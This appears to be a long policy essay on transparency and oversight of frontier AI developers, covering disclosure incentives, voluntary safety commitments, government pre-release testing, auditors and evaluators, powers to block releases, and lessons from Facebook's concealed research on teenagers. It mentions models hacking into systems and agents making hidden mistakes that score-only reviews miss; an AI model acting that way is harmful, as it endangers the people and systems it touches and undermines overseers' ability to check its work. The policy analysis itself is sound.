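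In a simple example, five AI developers have true safety scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each wants customers to rate it as highly as possible. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which, so they assume that any developer that doesn't publish its score has the average score of all those that don't. The table shows what happens if publishing is free, and if it costs a developer the equivalent of 12 points.

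| Scores of the silent developers | Score customers assume for each | Next to publish if it is free | Next to publish if it costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 (nets 38) |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 40 | 40 (nets 28) |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 | Nobody (30 would net 18) |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 | |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody | |

Suppose five developers have safety scores ranging from 10 to 50. If publishing is free, all but the worst developer reveal their scores, and customers can work out the last one by elimination, so a disclosure law would add nothing. If publishing costs 12, only the developers at 50 and 40 publish. Customers rate each of the other three at 20, which makes the most dangerous developer look twice as safe as it is.

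The cost could be the staff time needed to prepare results, the loss of a trade secret, or the risk of a plaintiff's lawyer quoting the document. An industry body could reduce this cost by agreeing on a common format and on what to leave out. If it fell to 4, every developer except the worst would publish again. Disclosure also depends on what customers expect. If they already expected the developer at 30 to publish, they would rate any silent developer at 15, the average of the two below it. The developer at 30 would then do better to publish, which would net it 18 even at the original cost. So an industry norm can sometimes sustain disclosure that would not have started without it.

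The result also fails when customers can't tell whether a company ran a test. Suppose publishing is free again, but customers think there is an even chance that any given developer never ran the test. An untested developer could be anywhere in the range, so customers assume it would score 30. A silent developer might be untested or might be hiding a low score, so customers rate it at about 26. The developers at 10 and 20 therefore do better by staying silent. A duty to register tests in advance, as the FDA requires for drug trials, would restore the incentive to publish without compelling anyone to publish a score.

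Three further conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI. Buyers must be able to trust a published score, but the developer usually runs and marks its own tests. The audience must also agree on which results are good, but a high score for hacking that alarms a security official may attract an investor, who takes it as a sign of a powerful model. Finally, the audience must care enough to act. A business that uses a model to draft contracts loses nothing if the same model would help a stranger plan a biological attack, so it has little reason to pay more for a safer one.

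The argument therefore works best for faults that hurt the customer, such as leaking private data. A developer may lose nothing by staying silent about dangers to people who are not its customers.

### What the companies have promised

If the market doesn't draw the information out, companies can still promise to run tests and meet standards. The White House commitments of 2023 were the first major set that they made to a government. Seven companies signed in July (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more in September, and Apple a year later. They made eight promises:

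- to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour;
- to share information about risks with governments and one another;
- to protect the weights of unreleased models;
- to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- to help people recognise AI-generated material;
- to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations;
- to do research on risks to society;
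- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies' promises to the White House were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Some were so vague that a company could hardly break them, and the White House created no mechanism for checking any of them. Wang and colleagues found that compliance by the end of 2024 was uneven, as far as company documents show.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This group was more international and included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the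 risk below that level. The Seoul commitments went further than Bletchley by calling for limits on acceptable risk, but they let each company choose its own limits.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. According to the paper, a good framework consists of "if-then" pairs: if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company must have safeguards of a stated strength in place or pause. Most of the published frameworks are looser. They use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as important as a pause, and several measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. If every company did that, one release with weak safeguards could lower the standard for all the others.

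The most recent American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its text, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it, commits each company to four layers of control:

- "robust internal controls" to monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking into systems;
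- an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they do;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four requires a company to publish its test results or give them to the government. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board. The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

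Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), but its legal force is unclear. The accord says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might punish a company for breaking them. Cato likes this arrangement because companies can choose an auditor without government licensing, and because an audit trail would help courts distinguish recklessness from an accident.

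Cato also admits that the accord leaves much open. Nobody has said who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a clean audit protects a company from prosecution. A new developer that never signed the accord would have no obligations under it. The vagueness could also hurt companies, since it gives the executive branch wide latitude to punish those it dislikes. A statute with narrow, explicit duties might suit them better in that respect.

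The signatories have since agreed to some deadlines. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, company representatives promised to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines are for setting up offices and procedures, and the companies still have to decide what the auditors will measure.

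In November ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in another voluntary pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and disclose their models' capabilities and risks. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

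Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a permanent organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Prothom Alo reports that it would turn the companies' promises into specific, testable standards, and that the three were still discussing whether it should also test models. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that in September they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

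Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned standards authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. But most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A voluntary body without government oversight would have FINRA's funding and expertise but little of its power. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues that the record of finance suggests only a narrow role for such bodies, even those with FINRA's power.

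### When self-regulation has worked

Supporters of industry standards find American nuclear power the most encouraging precedent. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a minor cooling fault. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46%, and every operator suffered for the failures of one. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety at all its plants. The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj argues in a Live Science opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, that AI developers are now "hostages of one another" in the same way, and have a selfish reason to police each other.

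*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO worked. Teams that included experienced staff from other companies inspected each plant and graded it. Chief executives then heard one another's grades at a private meeting, where a bad grade was humiliating. INPO kept its reports confidential, which encouraged operators to be frank. The argument about sharing with peers seems to have held true in this case.

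INPO also had a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had its own inspectors and the power to close plants. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Once the plant had stopped earning money, INPO pressed the owner's board to act, and this time the company's top managers left. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the later improvement in nuclear safety was due to INPO.

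The chemical industry's attempt at self-regulation went worse. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American manufacturers' association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, whose members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling emergencies. In its early years the programme had no independent inspections or explicit penalties.

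In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They compared toxic emissions from members' American plants with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such schemes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a careless company can benefit from the group's reputation without meeting its standards.

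King and Lenox's comparison may have missed differences between members and other companies, since members had chosen to join, and emissions are a poor measure of how well a plant prevents disasters like Bhopal. But they could check the programme only because a 1986 federal law required plants to report their emissions. If the association had controlled the figures, its members could have kept claiming success.

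AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in some respects. There are few of them, which makes it easier to notice a laggard, and a disaster with one company's model could bring severe restrictions on all. But AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, whereas most American nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost no customers by helping another operator run a safer plant. A modest accident at one AI company might even help its rivals, so only a very large one would hurt them all.

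Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, but AI developers cannot be sure of getting every company to join a similar effort. According to The Straits Times, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the real dispute was over "who writes" the rules. Chinese developers have even less reason to accept a standard written in California.

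The regulator is the hardest condition to meet. No American agency has general power to inspect frontier models and stop their release, as the nuclear commission could with reactors. The federal government does have blunter tools. About a month before Hassabis published his plan, it brought about the sudden shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5. Cato cites export controls on Anthropic's models as an example of a de facto market ban. The prospect of another shutdown may make companies more eager to agree on standards, but it would do more for safety if they knew which failures would trigger one and officials had evidence of those failures.

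Self-regulation may also need the government because competitors who meet to set standards risk breaking antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over an alleged agreement to slow the pace of development, according to Crowell & Moring. A committee that standardises the scoring of a cyber test is fairly safe, but one that tells its members to hold back a dangerous model is asking rivals to restrict what they sell, and would probably want a law to protect it.

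## Positions between the two: voluntary government testing and independent auditors

A developer that opposes a disclosure law can still let outsiders examine its models, either by giving government testers access under a voluntary agreement or by hiring private auditors and evaluators. Both arrangements partly address Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework, but the company still decides when to release a model. Critics say that examining a model achieves little unless somebody can also stop its release.

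### What government testers receive

Testing gives officials access to the model itself, which a disclosure law may not. They can repeat a developer's test with their own tools and a larger budget. In the network test described earlier, the model reached the database in two of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32% (the 95% confidence interval). If officials made 200 attempts and saw 20 successes, the range would narrow to about 6% to 15%.

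On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the American testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Evaluators from across government can take part, in classified facilities if necessary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as all the major American frontier developers, though that leaves out Meta.

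Access to a model doesn't by itself give testers access to the company's records. NIST's announcement mentions information-sharing, but it doesn't describe any duty to hand over internal test results. Testers who have a nearly finished model for a few weeks can't see how it behaved during training, or whether the developer's own staff found something worrying earlier. A disclosure law could require developers to share that information.

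UK AISI also relies on voluntary access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, one within days of his appointment. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but as of May it had no permanent legal standing.

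### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for government testing and gave the security agencies a leading role. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
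2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Its threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that greatly helped novices to make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

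The detailed framework was due by 1 August. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that on 4 August the White House told a handful of companies it would not publish the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already read a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Politico reporting summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The largest developers therefore know the rules and helped to amend them, while outside scientists and customers can't read them. Semafor also reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. CBS News' *White House framework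 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, but not the whole framework. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export controls on encryption used published thresholds, such as key length in bits, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the number of models reviewed, and the length and outcome of each review. This information seems unlikely to help an attacker.

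The order makes access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms, which limit what officials can publish about a developer's model. De Mooy writes that within days of the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models. By August, according to the Associated Press, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. Ministers and security officials can therefore learn from government testing while customers and independent researchers learn almost nothing.

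The order sets no penalty for companies that stop cooperating. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. De Mooy says the government has no statutory authority to demand a model unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

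Refusing could still hurt a developer's business. In June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that it then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied, and launched the model more widely on 9 July.

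The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that an official told CNBC the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases", and that companies take part by choice. This accurately describes the order, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its newest models and had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. The threat of a similar loss may well have made companies more cooperative, so the success of voluntary testing in 2026 is weak evidence that they would open their models to a government that could not threaten them.

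### Britain loses and regains access

AISI could make no such threat, and it turned out to depend on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

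According to Mint's account of the Politico report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The American official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" because the developers were American companies. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed the report.

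A British statute might not have prevented the interruption. Parliament could make pre-release testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, as the Commons business committee's proposal for a regulator implies. But a company that received a contrary request from Washington might keep the model off the British market to avoid offending either government. That would protect British customers from an untested model, but AISI would learn nothing about it, and hackers abroad could still use it against British targets.

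### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Private examiners could allow governments to hire fewer specialists themselves. An auditor checks whether a company does what its safety framework or the law requires, while an evaluator tests the model. In the network example, the auditor would check whether staff set the scoring rule before the first run and applied the company's threshold to the result. The evaluator might run the attack again.

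The value of voluntary government testing and independent audits depends on what the company lets outsiders see. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older ways of testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) look only at the final answer. An agent asked to book a flight may book the right one but make a huge mistake along the way. An outsider who receives the scores without the logs of the agent's steps would miss it.

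In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to build a market for such examiners in California. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme, supervised by the state's Government Operations Agency, in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI models and systems. These organizations must have appropriate expertise and meet requirements on their methods, according to a press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and McNerney says it enacts a recommendation of the panel behind the California report. The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

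Companies could already hire outside testers. Under SB 813, the state adds a way to tell qualified examiners from consultants who favor the developer. This matters because the theory that buyers will treat a developer's silence as bad news works only if they can trust published scores. But SB 813 is voluntary, unlike the audit duty in Illinois, so it does little about developers who publish nothing.

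It also matters who receives the auditor's report. Under the White House accord, the findings go to the company's own board. Federal guidance of 16 October goes a little further. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that NIST, the NSA and the federal cyber security agency recommended that developers have independent auditors check how they control and monitor their most capable agents, and share information on incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA. This sharing is voluntary, and the company itself passes on the information. If auditors had to report directly to a regulator, a company could not hide a bad finding, but its staff might speak to the auditors less freely.

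In September, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. An embedded evaluator could in principle watch tests as they happen, before anyone has decided which ones to report. This would address selective reporting, such as when a company runs twelve tests and describes only the best five. But the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. The arrangement is therefore weakest when an evaluator has found something the company would like to hide. Evaluators may also come to share the company's point of view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors permanently at American reactors, limits how long each can stay at one plant for that reason.

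A similar problem arises when a developer chooses and pays its auditor, because a harsh report can lose the auditor next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team check some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

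The researchers made all the changes together, so nobody can say how much of the effect was due to the new way of paying. A chimney's smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's ability to help with a biological attack. Still, the design would transfer fairly easily to AI. A state could charge developers a levy, assign auditors at random from a registry, and have government testers repeat a sample of their work. The main obstacle is that few organisations can test a frontier model competently, and choosing at random among three or four of them, some already working for the developers, would not make the audits very independent.

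Another remedy is to use assessors whom the government pays. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's assessments. These centres don't rely on developers' money, because their agreements with sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, and they already have secure premises and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions. However, the centres would work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

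Government testers also answer to politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this arrangement will lead to findings being altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others hope it will bring the centre prominence and money.

### The argument for power to block a release

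Even a truthful report from a well-paid auditor leaves the developer free to release the model. Suppose government testers have a model for 30 days and find on day 20 that it reaches the database in 15 of 20 attempts. They can warn the company and tell hospitals and power companies to prepare. If the company thinks a competitor will launch first, it may still release the model on day 31. If it publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them. People who want a power to block releases conclude that information without that power is not oversight. They add that the power would also improve the information, since drug companies hand over bad results partly because they can't sell the drug otherwise.

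This view has supporters who agree on little else. Amodei wants a federal agency able to block unsafe models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to vet models before release. Even administration officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. When Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested FDA-style reviews that month, colleagues had to walk the suggestion back, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

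The usual reply is that a government needs evidence before it blocks a model. No government has an agreed measure of how well a model must do on a cyber or biological test before it is too dangerous to sell, and test results are sometimes wrong. Suppose developers finish 20 models in a year, one of them dangerous, and a test fails 90% of dangerous models but also 20% of safe ones. On average it will fail 0.9 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones, so about four in five of the models it blocks will be safe. A regulator with that record would soon lose support, and might lose its powers before it tested the dangerous model.

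Supporters of blocking can accept the arithmetic and still want the power to block. If a failed test means a month's delay while officials test again, the year's false alarms cost the industry about four months of sales in total, spread over several companies. That loss may be worth accepting for a 90% chance of stopping the dangerous model, but it would not be if the test missed most dangerous models or if delays meant to be temporary tended to last for years.

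Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should bear the burden of proof when results are inconclusive. Drug companies have to show that a drug works, so inconclusive results count against them. The Commons business committee would similarly make developers of high-risk AI systems substantiate their safety claims. De Mooy would put the burden on the government. Under her proposal, a review would have a fixed time limit, after which the company could release the model unless officials invoked a defined legal power and gave written reasons. Officials could also choose a restriction short of a ban, such as a limited release or a delay for more tests, and the developer could appeal. Her scheme suits a government that doesn't yet trust its own tests, but a company could defeat it by cooperating slowly until time ran out, unless the limit excluded time testers spent waiting for access.

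The shutdown of Anthropic's models weakened the case for waiting to legislate until the science is better. The American government has shown that it will take a model off the market without agreed tests or published thresholds, using export rules that Congress did not write for the purpose. If legislators wait, officials can keep blocking models this way, and developers will have no set procedure for challenging those decisions.

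## What social media companies knew and what outsiders could see

Legislators waited to regulate social media. For most of the 2010s, the companies wrote their own rules on harmful material and decided how much to publish about the results. They also studied how their products affected users. Leaks and lawsuits have since exposed dozens of those studies, so in several cases we know both when a company's staff had a finding and when outsiders could first read it.

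### Rules the companies wrote themselves

Until 2018, Facebook published only a summary of its "community standards", the rules on what users could not post, while its moderators worked from a longer, confidential rulebook. The Guardian printed parts of that rulebook in May 2017 after a leak, and Facebook released its detailed guidelines in April 2018. A month later, it began to report how much prohibited material it found and removed, using its own categories and its own counts.

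Facebook then created an Oversight Board of outside lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, which started taking cases in October 2020. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its advice on policy doesn't. It has the right to ask Facebook questions, but it depends on the company for information. When it asked about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review, Facebook replied that the system affected only a small number of decisions. The Board learned that this answer was misleading only after a leak, when the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that the system had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The next month the Board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming".

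In Europe, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a voluntary code on disinformation in October 2018. They promised to close fake accounts, label political advertising and support research, and they reported on their own compliance. When the European Commission reviewed the code in September 2020, it found that companies applied it unevenly and that outsiders lacked the data to evaluate it. A stricter version with more detailed reporting followed in June 2022. Twitter (now X) left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company, and broke no law by doing so. The Commission made the code part of its regulatory system in July 2025, but companies can still choose whether to sign.

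### Facebook's research on teenagers

In January 2020 Instagram's staff invited Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who had warned about the app's effects on girls, to a briefing on their work against bullying and social pressure. Haidt later said nobody suggested that the company had "internal research showing a problem". The company's researchers had circulated two presentations on the subject in the three months before the briefing.

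Public statements in 2021 were also reassuring. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in March that research showed social apps could benefit mental health, and in May the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August two senators asked Facebook for its internal studies. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that did not include them and said it kept internal research confidential so that staff could speak frankly.

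The Wall Street Journal published the findings on 14 September 2021 in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021). Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied thousands of pages of company documents before she left. Two weeks after the article appeared, Facebook released the two 2019 presentations and added a critical note beside almost every slide.

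The first, from October 2019, drew on a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers who used Instagram, and on sessions with 40 teenagers whom the researchers chose because they already had problems such as low mood or poor body image. "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression," one slide read. According to Wells and colleagues, another slide showed that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced those thoughts to Instagram.

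Facebook objected that these percentages left out teenagers who had no problems and those who said none of their problems had begun on Instagram. Only 16 of the survey's 2,605 respondents said they had suicidal thoughts that started on the app. Facebook gave this as about 1%, though it is 0.6%.

The second presentation, from November 2019, reported a survey about "hard life moments". It covered 22,410 users in six countries, according to *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*. Each person answered yes or no to six randomly chosen questions about experiences in the past 30 days, such as loneliness or unhappiness with their body. Anyone who said yes could then get a follow-up survey asking whether Instagram had made one of those experiences better or worse. Among teenage girls with body-image problems, about a third said worse, 22% said better and 45.5% said it made no difference. The slide's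 headline was "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

The headline left out that the figure applied only to girls who already had the problem. Facebook added in its *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* that fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered the body-image questions. Even with a random sample, which this was not, a result of 32% from 150 answers has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Facebook also pointed out that the survey measured what users believed about Instagram, so it could not show what Instagram had caused.

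These objections are sound, but they apply equally to the findings that Facebook preferred. Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, stressed in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the girls affected said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. The article concluded that the app "helps many teens who are struggling", but the survey could not show this if it could not show harm.

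The company also had better evidence than the two presentations it released. Wells and colleagues describe 2021 surveys of tens of thousands of people, in which researchers matched users' answers with records of how long they had spent on Instagram and what they had seen there. Outside scientists could not do this. Facebook's executives liked to cite Andrew Przybylski of Oxford because his studies found little link between social media and depression. He complained that without data like Facebook's, "we can't study the active ingredient".

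In a product trial called Project Daisy, Instagram hid the number of "likes" on posts because teenagers in focus groups had said the counts made them anxious. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they had seen no change in overall well-being. Executives still argued for offering hidden counts as an option, partly because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared, and Instagram launched the option in May 2021. In this case, Mosseri did say publicly that it hadn't changed much about how users felt.

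Haugen told a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021 that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook" (Michigan Public, 2021). In her written statement, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she accused the company of harming children and weakening democracy. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, according to *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’* (East Idaho News). That might weaken her account of executives' motives, but it doesn't affect the documents, two of which Facebook had just published itself.

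### What later witnesses and lawsuits added

While Haugen was preparing her disclosures, Arturo Béjar, who had led the company's work on online safety, ran another survey. From 27 June to 8 July 2021, he asked Instagram users of all ages what they had encountered in the previous seven days. The campaign group CCDH obtained a copy. According to its report *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, 11.9% of the users had received unwanted sexual advances, 25.3% had seen hateful material and 6.7% had seen material about self-harm. Béjar told Congress about the risks to children in November 2023.

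Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, answered that surveys of users' perceptions and its own counts of prohibited posts measure different things. They do, and the results can differ greatly. Its public reports gave the proportion of views that contained prohibited material, which for hate speech was far below 1%. Suppose that three views in 10,000 contain hate speech, and that a user sees 1,000 posts a week. The chance of seeing at least one hateful post in a week is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. Both figures can be accurate, but the company published the first kind, and a parent would learn much more from the second.

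Project Mercury, a study Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen, came closest to testing cause and effect. Its pilot found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta then ended the work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result, according to unredacted court filings described in The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). American school districts suing Meta had obtained the documents. They claimed that the company never disclosed the results and had "lied to Congress about what it knew", Fast Company reported. According to the filings, an employee compared the decision with tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

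Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, gave a different explanation. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, and if they expect to feel better, they may say they do. According to his statement in Legal Reader, the pilot was meant to find out whether the researchers could overcome this problem, and the project stopped because the pilot failed. That is a reasonable scientific ground for distrusting the result, but it doesn't explain why outsiders could not read the pilot and judge for themselves, especially since Meta took part in other experiments with a similar weakness.

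In those experiments, run before the 2020 American election, academics and Meta's researchers paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of emotional state, compared with people who left for only one week. That is about a fifth of the average effect of antidepressants in the FDA's files. The direction of Mercury's result was therefore probably right, but Meta had grounds for thinking that the true effect was small for the average user. The participants were adults, so the result doesn't show what happens to teenage girls.

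| Research | Staff had results | Outsiders could read about them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage survey and focus groups | October 2019 | September 2021 | Nearly 2 years |
| "Hard life moments" survey | November 2019 | September 2021 | Nearly 2 years |
| Project Mercury pilot | 2019 or 2020 | November 2025 | 5 to 6 years |
| Survey of bad experiences | July 2021 | November 2023 | Over 2 years |

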